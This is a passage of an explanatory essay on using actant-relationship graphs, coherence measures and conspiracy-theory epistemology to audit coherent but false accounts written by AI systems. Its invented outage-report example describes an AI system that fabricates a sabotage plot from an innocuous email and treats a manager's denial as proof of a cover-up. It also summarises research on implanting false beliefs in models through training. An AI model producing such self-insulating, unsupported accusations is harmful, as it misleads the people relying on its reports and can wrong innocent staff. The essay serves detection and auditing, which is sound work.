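# Narrative graph analysis as a test for coherent but false accounts from AI systems

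## Stories as graphs and the AI error in question

Narrative graph analysis is a method of studying stories as networks. The nodes, called actants, are the people, groups, places, objects and ideas that play a part in the story. Each edge is labelled with what one actant does to another or how the two are related, and the whole network is called an actant-relationship graph. Folklorists and engineers developed the method to study rumours, legends and conspiracy theories, and they have proposed that the shape of the graph helps to tell an invented plot from a real one. Language models now write incident reports, briefings and research summaries, and some of their errors resemble the accounts that folklorists study because the parts fit together but the whole is false. Whether the method can help to find such errors is an open question.

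### Errors between the facts

Checkers usually assess a long AI answer one statement at a time. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing AI-written text, describes the standard score. A checker splits the answer into n short statements, searches a trusted source for a passage that supports each one, and counts the supported statements, S. Factual precision is S/n. This method works well when an answer contains a wrong date.

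Checking a text statement by statement works badly when the error lies in how the statements connect. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test of 1,303 items from the plots of television series and books. For each item, they had a language model break a correct summary into events and retell them in a different order, so that every event stayed true to the source but the implied causes changed. In the paper's example, Mike turns violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence. FactScore, which checks each statement separately, scored 50.45 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of true summaries from false ones. GPT-4o mini, the small model behind FactScore, scored 64.23 when it judged each text as a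 whole. Today's models would probably do better at judging whole texts, but a better model would not fix the statement-by-statement check, because every statement is true. The researchers had a model write the misleading texts on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models do this unprompted.

There is some reason to expect that they do. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes models' tendency to "snowball", or elaborate on a flawed premise to keep their answers consistent. They sometimes do this on matters they get right when the question is worded differently. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) found that the false outputs in popular hallucination benchmarks were more story-like and more coherent than the true ones. This is a difference in averages, on models now at least two years old, and is not grounds for judging any single text false.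 But it does mean that coherence, the degree to which a set of claims fit together, is weak evidence that an AI answer is true.

### The outage report

In an invented example, a company's directors ask an AI system to go through the records and explain a run of outages. The system's report blames the outages on a plot in which Reyes, an engineer with a grudge against the manager Cole, sabotaged the backups on behalf of a rival firm, Northgate. The report has nine actants in three groups, and one email connects the groups.

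| Group | Relationships in the outage report | True in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Reyes reports to Cole; Cole put a warning in the personnel file; the personnel file describes Reyes | All three |
| Infrastructure | The cloud region hosts the database; the cloud region runs the backup job; the backup job copies the database | All three |
| Competitor | Northgate employs the recruiter; Northgate announced the product launch; the recruiter hires for the product launch | All three |
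| The email | Reyes wrote the email; the email signals sabotage of the backup job; the email confirms a deal with the recruiter | Only the first |

Suppose there was no plot. The backup job had been overrunning and locking the database, and the email ("Done by Friday, then it's their problem") was about clearing out a rented flat. Ten of the twelve relationships are true, so the account's factual precision is 10/12, or about 0.83, even though it is wrong about the only thing the directors wanted to know. The two false relationships are also hard to refute, because no company record shows what Reyes meant by "it".

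Each of the three groups belongs to a domain, an area of life whose actants normally deal with one another, and forms a small triangle on the graph. An analyst who did not know the domains in advance could estimate them by looking for communities, which are sets of nodes linked more densely to each other than to the rest of the graph. The email is a linking source, a node that joins otherwise unconnected domains. A linking source is often a document together with somebody's reading of it. In the removal test, the analyst deletes the email and its three edges, and the graph splits into three separate pieces.

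The example is simplified. A real engineer probably maintains the backup job, and if the system had stated this, the staff and infrastructure parts of the graph would stay connected even without the email. A graph's structure therefore depends on which facts the writer states.

The directors then tell the system that Cole denies knowing of any plot, and the system adds the denial to its report as a sign that Cole is hiding something. The account has become self-insulating, meaning that the system explains away evidence that would refute the account, or even counts that evidence as support.

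### From Propp to Greimas

The word "actant" is older than the software. Herman (2000), in *Existentialist Roots of Narrative Actants*, traces the idea to two sources. In 1928 the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp described folktale characters by what they do for the plot and reduced them to seven roles, including the villain, the helper and the false hero. In 1959 the French linguist Lucien Tesnière compared the sentence to a small drama in which the verb is the action and the "actants" are whatever takes part in it. The semiotician Algirdas Julien Greimas combined these ideas in 1966. If a story is like a long sentence, its characters are like grammatical positions, and an analyst can describe them without referring to their psychology.

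Greimas's model has six such positions, in three pairs. A subject seeks an object; a sender starts the quest and a receiver benefits from it; a helper assists and an opponent obstructs. These are roles, and the characters who fill them are actors. In two of Herman's examples, Claudius in *Hamlet* and the Devil in *The Brothers Karamazov* both fill the role of opponent. Several actors can share one role. An actor can also hold more than one role, and Greimas (1987), in *On Meaning*, an English collection of his essays, gives the example of Tom Thumb, who is the hero of his tale and also, from the giant's point of view, food.

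The outage report fits the scheme easily. Reyes is the subject, the outages are the object, the recruiter is the helper, and Cole is the opponent. Northgate is both sender and receiver, which *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (2024), a paper that applies the six roles to news articles, calls actant syncretism. But a true account of industrial sabotage would fit just as easily, and Greimas had no interest in that difference. He did write about truth and lies, but as combinations of being and seeming within a story. A hero in disguise is a hero without seeming to be one, which is a secret, while a traitor who passes for loyal is a case of a lie. Greimas treated these relations as independent of the world outside the story and spoke of the "intrinsic truth of the story". In the outage report, Reyes's good behaviour at work is a lie in his sense, whether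 or not the actual Reyes was loyal.

Computational folklorists use a looser version of the model. They call Reyes, Cole and the database actants, where Greimas would call them actors and keep "actant" for the roles. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative…* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) lists three components taken from Greimas: actants, the relationships between them, and a sequencing of those relationships. The first two become nodes and edges, but a plain network of nodes and labelled edges doesn't record the order in which things happened. A true summary and a reordered, misleading retelling of the kind Zheng and colleagues constructed contain the same people doing the same things to each other, so the two should produce nearly the same graph. The basic method should therefore miss this kind of coherent falsehood, though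 this is an inference from the definitions that nobody has tested on those texts.

### Fragments of a shared story

Greimas's scheme describes one complete tale, but people rarely tell rumours in full. They allude to them, add a detail, or pass on only the frightening part. In *Toward a Generative Model of Legend*, Tangherlini (2017) uses a model that works at three scales to explain how these fragments can still form a stable story.

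The largest scale is the structure of the genre. A legend, a story told as true, introduces a community of insiders and a threat or disruption, then shows a strategy for dealing with it and the result. Many rumours stop at the threat and leave the strategy to the listener. The smallest scale is the single telling, including the teller's own comments, and it is the only level a researcher can observe and record directly. Tangherlini places the narrative framework between the two. It is the full graph of actants and relationships behind the many partial tellings. The domain limits which actants the framework can contain. In nineteenth-century Denmark, these could include a witch who stole milk from the cows.

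The middle and bottom levels shape each other. To tell a story, someone picks a few actants and relationships from the framework. Each use strengthens those edges and makes them more likely to appear in the next telling, while unused edges fade. Listeners also correct a teller who strays, and may stop listening to one who persists. The framework therefore settles quickly and then resists change. Just Matthias Thiele, who collected Danish legends in the early 1820s, found the stories so predictable that he wanted to interrupt his informants and tell the rest himself.

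Tangherlini applies the model to 3,127 Danish legends about witches and folk healers and to some two million posts on parenting sites, where vaccination was one of the topics. Tangherlini uses Pizzagate, an invented scandal about a Washington pizzeria, and Bridgegate, a real one about lane closures in New Jersey, as framing examples. In a 2020 paper, Tangherlini and colleagues give the idea a statistical form in which every post is a partial sample from a hidden graph that software estimates from the whole collection. They also hypothesize that conspiracy theories join several domains through somebody's reading of hidden knowledge, while real conspiracies tend to stay inside one, and this hypothesis makes the method interesting for auditing.

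These methods were designed for human storytelling, and their use on AI systems is a proposal that still needs testing. Related research does not provide that test. *Extracting narrative signals from public discourse* (2024) builds an "actantial graph" of 1,518 nodes and 1,781 edges from political speeches. *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories* (2026) examines whether the structure of a narrative at one moment predicts the relationships that appear next. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) does analyse text by language models, but that text is fiction, where an invented plot is not an error.

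The analogy also has an obvious weakness. The folklorists' model attributes a story's stability to many tellers who repeat it and correct one another, whereas the outage report was written once by one system. An auditor could ask that system for fifty reports and pool them, but fifty reports from one system are not equivalent to posts by fifty people on a forum, and the process that keeps a legend stable may be absent. Tangherlini mentioned machine-generated posts only in a footnote, saying that bots' ability to pass for human storytellers indirectly confirms the folklorists' model. That is at best a hint that the analogy holds.

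### Answers, conversations and beliefs

People who worry about coherent falsehoods in AI often describe the problem in terms of a "world model", a phrase with several meanings. Broadly, it means whatever a system represents about how things are and how they work, as an observer infers it from the system's answers, behaviour or internal activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…*, offer a much stricter definition based only on the network's internals.

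Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, w. A camera turns the room into an image, α(w), and the early layers of the network turn the image into internal activity, f(α(w)). Now suppose that a simple function g can read the robot's position on a floor plan from that activity. The network contains a world model if g's reading agrees with the position φ(w) that a person would mark on the plan by looking at the room:

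g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice the match is approximate. Both g and φ must be simple, or almost anything would meet the definition. The world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the camera image, since otherwise the map was already in the data. Researchers call g a probe, meaning a simple classifier or other simple readout that they train on a model's internal activity to recover some property, such as a position or the truth of a sentence. Good behaviour alone does not meet the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

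*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses a working definition of belief that avoids the question of consciousness. Under this definition, a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict what it does. The AI system in the example would therefore believe in the plot if it also acted on it, say by advising the directors to suspend Reyes.

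An audit could therefore examine three objects. The simplest is a written answer, such as the outage report. It is fixed and complete, and anyone can turn it into a graph. The graph describes only the text.

A long conversation is harder to analyze because some edges of the graph come from the user and some from the system, and an auditor has to track who introduced each edge and when. For example, a director who talks to the system every evening for a fortnight might suggest in the first week that Northgate might be involved, and the system might repeat this in the second week as an established fact. Conversation also changes the beliefs a model states. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a set of language models psychological surveys of basic beliefs about the world. The same model's answers varied little when the survey was repeated, but after a 60-message dialogue between two copies of a model,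 its stated worldview shifted in a consistent direction. The size of this shift may not carry over to conversations with human users.

Neither kind of text can establish the model's internal beliefs. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that a model's answer about a fact can differ greatly from how the model uses that fact. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. A false claim that researchers deliberately put into a model this way is called an implanted belief. Under direct questioning, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a guessing game that used their yes-or-no answers to pick a city card, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the truth. The opposite mismatch also occurred. After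 training on half as many false statements, one small model still gave the right capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 12 of the 18 game boards that flipped from the true city to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment is closer to storytelling. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The models often dropped the figure of 183 and kept the arrests. In graph terms, they lost a detail but kept an edge, which is a reason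 to think that relationships are worth auditing. The experiment covered only one story and one family of models, and the number of answers asserting arson arrests varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs. Tian and Rizoiu also looked only at what the models wrote and which answers they rated likelier. A researcher would have to probe a model's internals to learn what it represents when it writes nothing about arson.

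## Why a coherent account can be false and resist refutation

The outage report has two features that an auditor might treat as warning signs. Its parts fit together better than the records alone justify, and when Cole denied knowing of a plot, the system treated the denial as evidence of the plot. Neither feature proves that an account is false, because the parts of a true account of sabotage would also fit together, and real accomplices also deny involvement. Philosophers and psychologists have studied both features for decades in human witnesses and believers. Applying their results to the outage report is reasoning by analogy, but the results give an auditor a fairly exact idea of what to look for.

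### A score for coherence

In 1999 the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of coherence for two claims, A and B. It divides the probability that both are true by the probability that both would be true if they were unrelated:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The score is 1 for unrelated claims, above 1 when each claim makes the other more likely, and 0 when they cannot both be true. For example, if the backup job overruns on one night in ten, the database locks on one night in ten, and both happen on one night in twenty, the score is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5, so the two claims fit together well.

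If B is the same claim as A, and A has a probability of 0.01, then "A and B" also has a probability of 0.01, and the score is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.01), or 100. Stating the claim a third time raises the score to 10,000. The repetition adds no evidence, yet the score rises, and it rises faster when the claim was less likely to begin with.

Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes several rival measures of coherence. One divides P(A and B) by P(A or B), so any repeated claim gets the top score of 1. Olsson has suggested that this ratio measures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's measures how striking the agreement is. Striking agreement is a good reason to ask where the claims came from, but it isn't yet evidence that they are true.

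Laurence BonJour, who defended coherence as the basis of justified belief in 1985, assessed it by several criteria rather than a single number. A set of beliefs becomes more coherent as its members support one another more, and less coherent if it falls into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained. By these criteria, the two false relationships improve the outage report. Without them, the staff, infrastructure and competitor groups are barely connected and the outages are unexplained. The true explanation (a slow backup job, and an email about a flat) accounts for the outages but leaves Northgate unconnected to anything. The false account is therefore more coherent than the true one, at least in this respect.

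Adding a claim can also make an account more coherent while lowering the probability that all of it is true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued this in 1994, and Olsson's entry illustrates it with a bird. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit well, but three claims can't be more likely to be true together than two of them alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson objected that if a separate source reports that Tweety is a penguin, the report is new evidence, and the longer account may end up more probable than the shorter one was. This objection doesn't apply to the claim that Reyes's email signals sabotage, because the AI system had no source for it. By adding the claim itself, the system made its account more coherent and less probable.

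### Copies and independent witnesses

Courts and historians rightly rely on agreement between accounts. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told many different false stories, so they would be very unlikely to all tell the same one by chance.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the word "independently". Take a claim with a prior probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. A witness reports it, and such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This factor of four is the report's likelihood ratio, and each independent report multiplies the odds by it:

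1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 16/25, or 0.64

If the second witness copied the first, the second report would have appeared whether the claim was true or not. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 4/9 and the probability is 4/13, or 0.31. If it is uncertain whether the second witness copied, the probability falls in between. For example, if each witness reports the claim with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, and there is an even chance that the second copied the first, the probability is 0.40. Shogenji's score is 10 in all three cases, because it depends on what the witnesses claim and not on how they came to claim it.

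Independence has an exact meaning here. Once somebody knows whether the claim is true, the first report must give no further clue about whether the second will appear:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

E₁ and E₂ are the two reports. Witnesses who have never met can fail this condition if they read the same newspaper.

BonJour believed that enough independent agreement would support a claim even if each witness alone was worthless. Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility, and Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right under this definition of independence. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so adding any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Agreement can therefore support a claim only if the witnesses already have some credibility.

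This problem is acute for an auditor who collects fifty reports from one AI system. Fifty independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would make the plot practically certain. But if the system misreads the email for the same reason each time, the auditor has close to one report and forty-nine copies, and the probability stays near 0.31. Reports from several systems would also add less evidence than the same number of independent reports if the developers trained those systems on much the same text. The same problem affects methods that search for a model's true beliefs by looking for mutually consistent answers.

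### Two impossibility results

More coherent testimony is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) each proved this for every coherence measure that, like Shogenji's, depends only on the probabilities of the claims themselves.

In an example modeled on Olsson's proof, two witnesses independently name Reyes as the culprit. Each witness either knows who did it or picks a name at random from a list of suspects who are initially equally likely to be guilty. The probability that Reyes is guilty depends on the length of the list and on how likely each witness is to know.

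| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

If the witnesses are probably guessing, Reyes is more likely to be guilty when the list is short, because a shorter list made Reyes a likelier culprit before anyone testified. With better witnesses, Reyes is more likely to be guilty when the list is long, because two people guessing from ten names would seldom agree. Shogenji's score is 2 for the short list and 10 for the long one, however good the witnesses are, so it ranks the cases wrongly in the first row of the table. A measure that scored the short list higher would rank them wrongly in the second row.

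Olsson's theorem covers any measure that gives different scores in cases like these. Olsson keeps the probability that a witness is reliable fixed and lets the prior probability of the claim vary, as the example does. Bovens and Hartmann keep both fixed, which is a stricter comparison. They found two sets of three claims, one more likely to be true when the witnesses' reliability is low and the other when it is high. Whichever set a measure scores as more coherent is therefore less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

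Some defenders of coherence reply that a fair comparison should hold even more things fixed. Olsson warns in his entry that this risks making the link between coherence and truth hold by definition. A better reply is that higher coherence usually, though not always, goes with higher probability. Staffan Angere found this in computer simulations for almost all the established measures of coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters* (2023), Hartmann and Borut Trpin introduce a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals do, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is missing. In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche defends the weaker view that learning that a set of claims is coherent raises the probability that they are true, though perhaps only slightly.

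This reply is convincing against anyone who thinks the theorems make coherence worthless, but it doesn't justify relying on coherence to judge the outage report. The company's directors can get more direct evidence by reading the backup logs or asking Reyes about the email. And if they know how strongly each record bears on the plot, coherence may add nothing. In *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, Shogenji considers a simple model in which the prior probability and the bearing of each piece of evidence on the hypothesis fully determine the result. The two-witness calculation works this way, since 0.64 comes from a prior and two likelihood ratios, with no term for coherence.

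### Errant data and widening plots

A coherent but false account is more harmful when contrary facts don't refute it, and Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, explains why they often don't. Conspiracy theories usually begin with what he calls errant data, which are facts that the official account handles badly. The official account doesn't explain some of these facts, but doesn't conflict with them either. For example, early news reports after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing suggested that a federal agency had received a warning. Other errant data seem to contradict the official account. Timothy McVeigh, whom a jury convicted of the bombing, fled in a car without licence plates, which is hard to reconcile with his being a competent ringleader.

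A conspiracy theory explains both the official facts and the errant data, so it appears to be the better theory. Keeley answers that even the best possible theory should leave some data unexplained, because some of the data are false. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) adds that conspiracy theories tend to have errant data of their own. In the outage example, sabotage would explain the odd email but not why the backup job had been overrunning.

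Keeley thinks it is wrong to object that nothing could ever refute such a theory, because investigators of a plot, unlike physicists studying neutrinos, face opponents who hide things. Richard Nixon obstructed the investigation of Watergate, and Oliver North obstructed that of the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels. Investigators who dropped any suspicion that contrary evidence seemed to refute might have given up on both scandals too early. Keeley also lists typical features of unwarranted conspiracy theories, including a rival official story, sinister aims and links between seemingly unrelated events, and finds that both of these real plots had all of them. This is a problem for any audit designed to recognise a false plot by its form.

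For Keeley, the fault is that the believer has to distrust more and more people over time. The Oklahoma City theory at first implicated a few agents of one federal agency. When the FBI and other agencies investigated and reported no such plot, believers had to include them in it, along with reporters who they assumed had found the truth and kept quiet. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes the same process. Believers say that an object that contradicts the theory was planted, that a witness who contradicts it may have been bribed, and that a newspaper that finds nothing is complicit.

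Philosophers call this way of protecting a belief from evidence an immunizing strategy. Some distinguish between defences that are part of the belief itself and arguments that the believer brings in from outside. If the AI system dismissed a clean backup log by saying that logs are often unreliable, it would be bringing in an outside argument. Its treatment of Cole's denial is a defence that is part of the belief, because the idea of a plot already includes the plotters lying about it.

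### When resistance is irrational

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, disagrees with Keeley about unfalsifiability. She grants that belief in a plot justifies some resistance to contrary evidence, but argues that complete resistance is always irrational for a belief about events in the world. A belief in a conspiracy C is self-insulated, in her sense, if

P(C | E) = P(C)

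for any contrary evidence E that the believer might meet in normal circumstances. (Oracles and time travel don't count.) Napolitano also counts a belief as self-insulated if evidence can lower the believer's confidence somewhat but never below a certain threshold.

A believer who follows the rules of probability can satisfy this equation only by already being certain of the plot, or if every possible piece of contrary evidence is equally likely with the plot and without it. Nobody can reasonably be certain of a secret plot, and Napolitano argues that only a very vague theory can meet the second condition. "Someone arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001 and is hiding the truth" is compatible with almost any finding, so it predicts nothing and explains little. A theory that government officials brought down the Twin Towers with nano-thermite does make predictions, and it loses support when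 investigators fail to find enough explosive residue. The believer can rescue it by changing the details after each finding, but is then no longer responding to the evidence.

By this standard the outage report starts out as a fairly good theory, because it makes specific claims about Reyes, the backup job and Northgate, and any of them could prove false. An auditor should worry if the system responds to each failed claim by making its account vaguer, so that "Reyes sabotaged the backups for Northgate" becomes "someone inside was helping a competitor". Napolitano also treats self-insulation as a feature of how someone holds a belief, so one person's belief in a theory can be self-insulated while another person's belief in the same theory is not. An auditor therefore can't establish self-insulation from a single report.

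Changing details can also be reasonable. Gershman (2018) points out in *How to never be wrong* that scientists never test a theory alone, but always together with auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the theory to what they observe. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and posited an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had pointed to Neptune, then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually accounted for the oddity. The two explanations had the same form, and nobody could have known which was true without looking for the planets.

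Gershman uses probability theory to divide the blame for a failed prediction between the central hypothesis h and the auxiliary a. If the data show only that h and a are not both true, the new probability of h is

P(h | data) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The less confident a person was in an auxiliary assumption, the more a failed prediction counts against that assumption and the less it counts against the central hypothesis. This can happen without wishful thinking. *Bayesian Belief Protection*, by Nina Poth and Krzysztof Dolega, applies this reasoning to conspiracy theories and argues that keeping a core belief in a conspiracy can be rational when it is part of a network of such assumptions.

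### An inquiry that finds nothing

In one example, the directors give the plot a probability of 0.30 and order an inquiry, which finds nothing. The probability of finding nothing is 0.95 if there was no plot, 0.10 if there was a plot but no cover-up, and 0.98 if there was a plot and a cover-up. How the result should change the directors' estimate therefore depends heavily on whether they assume that any plot was covered up.

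The directors still have to decide how likely a cover-up would be if there were a plot. At 0.2, the probability of finding nothing given a plot is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.276. Belief in the plot should then fall to

(0.30 × 0.276) / (0.30 × 0.276 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.11

At 0.95, an inquiry would find nothing with probability 0.936 if there were a plot and 0.95 if there were not, so the directors would learn almost nothing from the inquiry.

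| Chance of a cover-up, given a plot | Chance that the inquiry finds nothing, given a plot | Belief in the plot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.276 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | 0.408 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.936 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.31 |

Gershman's formula gives similar results, 0.08 and 0.29, for cover-up chances of 0.2 and 0.95. It assumes that an inquiry will always expose a plot that isn't covered up and will find nothing in every other case.

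In the last row of the table, a clean inquiry slightly supports the existence of a plot, though Napolitano finds it hard to see how evidence that seems to count against a plot could ever support it. With these numbers, this happens once the chance of a cover-up passes about 0.97, because people who are hiding something then produce a clean inquiry a little more reliably than innocent people do.

Each update in the table is valid, so a director who ends at 0.30 has made no arithmetic mistake. Any fault lies in the 0.95. Keeley's point about growing distrust shows what the director must accept to use that figure. If a cover-up needs ten people to keep quiet, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten stay quiet is about 0.35. Belief in the plot then falls to 0.16. This calculation does not apply to a cover-up that one person could carry out by deleting the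 evidence.

It also matters when the director chose the number. Someone who put the probability of a cover-up, given a plot, at 0.2 before the inquiry, and raises it to 0.95 afterwards to keep belief in the plot at 0.30, has not updated on the evidence. The inquiry does make a cover-up more likely, but not by nearly enough to justify 0.95. Starting from 0.2, the probability of a cover-up given a plot should rise to 0.71. The overall probability of a plot with a cover-up rises only from 0.06 to 0.08, and belief in the plot drops from 0.30 to 0.11. The remaining belief is harder to shift. If a second, independent inquiry finds nothing, it falls only to 0.09. Resistance can therefore build up even in someone who updates correctly.

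An auditor still cannot treat talk of a cover-up as a sign that an account is false. For Watergate, 0.95 would have been a better estimate than 0.2.

### Contradictory beliefs

The discussion so far has assumed that a believer's account is consistent, whether true or false. Psychologists have asked whether real believers' accounts are consistent. In 1994 the sociologist Ted Goertzel described "monological" belief systems, in which conspiracy beliefs serve as evidence for one another and the facts of each case matter little.

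*Rational conspiracy theorists* (2012), a university blog post, summarizes two 2012 studies in which Wood, Douglas and Sutton took the idea further. Among 137 participants, the more strongly people believed that Princess Diana faked her own death, the more strongly they believed that she was murdered. Among 102 participants, belief that Osama bin Laden was already dead when US forces raided his compound was positively correlated with belief that he was still alive. If this means that people accept both halves of a contradiction, then the beliefs in a monological system are linked by something more general, such as distrust of officials, rather than by the details of any one story.

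The correlation is weaker evidence of contradiction than it seems. If three people rate both Diana theories from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7, and one gives both a 1, another gives both a 2, and the third gives both a 3, the correlation is perfect even though nobody believes either theory. Someone who gives each theory a probability of 0.4 isn't contradicting themselves either, because they can think the official story is probably wrong without knowing what happened instead. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, argues that the fallacies across this body of research are so obvious, and err so consistently in the same direction, that it is reasonable to suspect bias.

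Cruz, Miani and Lewandowsky use a better test in their recent reanalysis, *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Are More Often Incoherent*. They treat the theories as contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, so the two probabilities must not add up to more than 1. Someone who gives 0.7 to a faked death and 0.6 to a murder exceeds that limit by 0.3. The researchers measure the error as the distance to the nearest coherent answer, here 0.55 and 0.45, which is about 0.21 away.

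They applied the test to 8 studies with 8,590 participants and found that people who believe more in conspiracy theories are incoherent more often and to a greater degree. *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, which describes the same reanalysis, reports that about 40% of participants with a strong general tendency to believe in conspiracies endorsed at least one logically incompatible theory, and that the strongest believers had a 91% probability of being incoherent.

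This answers the objection about correlations, because the test uses each person's own answers. But some of the association is expected. Two low probabilities can never add up to more than 1, so a person who doubts every conspiracy theory cannot fail the test, while a person who finds many of them plausible can easily fail it. The 40% figure also means that most people in the high group endorsed no such combination, so an auditor could not count on finding a contradiction.

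Interviews suggest that believers are more varied than the word "monological" implies. In *Beyond “monologicality”?*, Franks, Bangerter and colleagues (2017) distinguished five types of believer, who differed in how they saw reality, their opponents and the prospects for change. Many were hopeful about the future. In *The Conspiracy Frame*, Hills (2024) uses a two-level network, with links within and between theories, to study whether a general belief in conspiracies ties separate theories together. If it does, a person could be confident that officials are hiding something even when the separate theories conflict.

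These findings all concern people. If an AI system behaved similarly, each of its reports might be consistent when read alone, and the contradiction would appear only between reports. For example, Reyes might sabotage the backups in March in one report but have left the company in February in another. An auditor who checked one report at a time would miss the contradiction.

### What the graph of the outage report contains

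An actant-relationship graph gives an auditor some of what they need to examine such accounts. It shows the links between actants, so the auditor can see that only a single email connects three domains. If the auditor also records the source document for each edge, the graph shows how many claims depend on that email and how many have other support.

The graph leaves out much of the rest. Two memos that both name Reyes would appear as two sources for the same edge whether the writers worked separately or one copied the other, although the claim would have a probability of 0.64 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. The auditor could add an edge labelled "copied from", but only after finding out about the copying by other means. The basic graph also has no probabilities, so it uses the same kind of edge for "the cloud region hosts the database", which anyone can check, and "the email signals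 sabotage". Two contradictory edges would not stand out unless somebody had marked them as incompatible.

After the inquiry found nothing, the system might add that Northgate had blocked it. The new edge in the graph would not show whether a cover-up had ever been likely, or whether the system thought of it only after the inquiry found nothing. To learn how an account changes in response to evidence, an auditor would have to compare graphs drawn before and after the evidence arrives. If the graph gains an edge with each contrary finding and never loses one, there is reason to suspect self-insulation, though an honest history of Watergate, written as the investigation went on, might have grown in much the same way.

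## Turning text into a graph of actors and relationships

Anyone can draw the graph of the outage report by hand in a few minutes, but an auditor with thousands of pages needs software, and the software's mistakes become part of the graph. The pipeline that Tangherlini and colleagues published in 2020 shows every step. They built it for human writing and ran it on 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate and 385 news reports about Bridgegate. Language models can now do much of the same work, though researchers have mostly tested them on human writing too.

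### From sentences to triples

The pipeline is based on the assumption that a person writing a post first picks a context, such as an election campaign or a restaurant. Each context has its own probabilities for which actants appear, and the writer draws a few actants according to those probabilities. The writer then draws a relationship for each pair of actants, also according to a set of probabilities, and puts the result into words.

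People don't write at random, but assuming they do lets software work backwards from a large collection of posts to estimate the hidden graph. A single report is a very small sample. The model also has no term for whether a relationship is real, so it treats true and false statements the same way.

The software first breaks each sentence into triples of the form (argument, relation, argument). The arguments are noun phrases and the relation is usually a verb. For example, "The email that Reyes wrote confirms a deal with the recruiter" becomes (Reyes, wrote, email) and (email, confirms deal with, recruiter). Two standard tools for this are a dependency parser, which maps a sentence's grammar, and a semantic role labeller, which identifies who did what to whom.

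Each edge joins only two actants, so a sentence with three has to be split into pairs. Tangherlini and colleagues split a false Pizzagate claim, that a man used a restaurant to hide a crime, into three pairs. In one of them the restaurant "hosted" the crime, although the original sentence has no such verb. So even a method based on grammar can add small details that the text doesn't state.

Pronouns cause more trouble, so a further tool reads the sentences of a post together and replaces "he" or "they" with the noun it probably refers to. If a report reads "Cole warned Reyes. He then changed the backup job", "he" could be either man, and a wrong choice attaches the edge to the wrong one. To limit such errors, the pipeline ignores a replacement that would swap a pronoun for a long noun phrase, and it discards a relationship when the sentence is very long and the two actants are far apart.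 These rules lose some real relationships but allow more confidence in the rest.

### From phrases to nodes

People refer to the same actant in many ways, so the software groups related phrases at two levels. A supernode collects all the phrases connected with one actant, such as Hillary Clinton. Its subnodes separate that actant's roles or aspects, such as Clinton's supporters and the Clinton Foundation.

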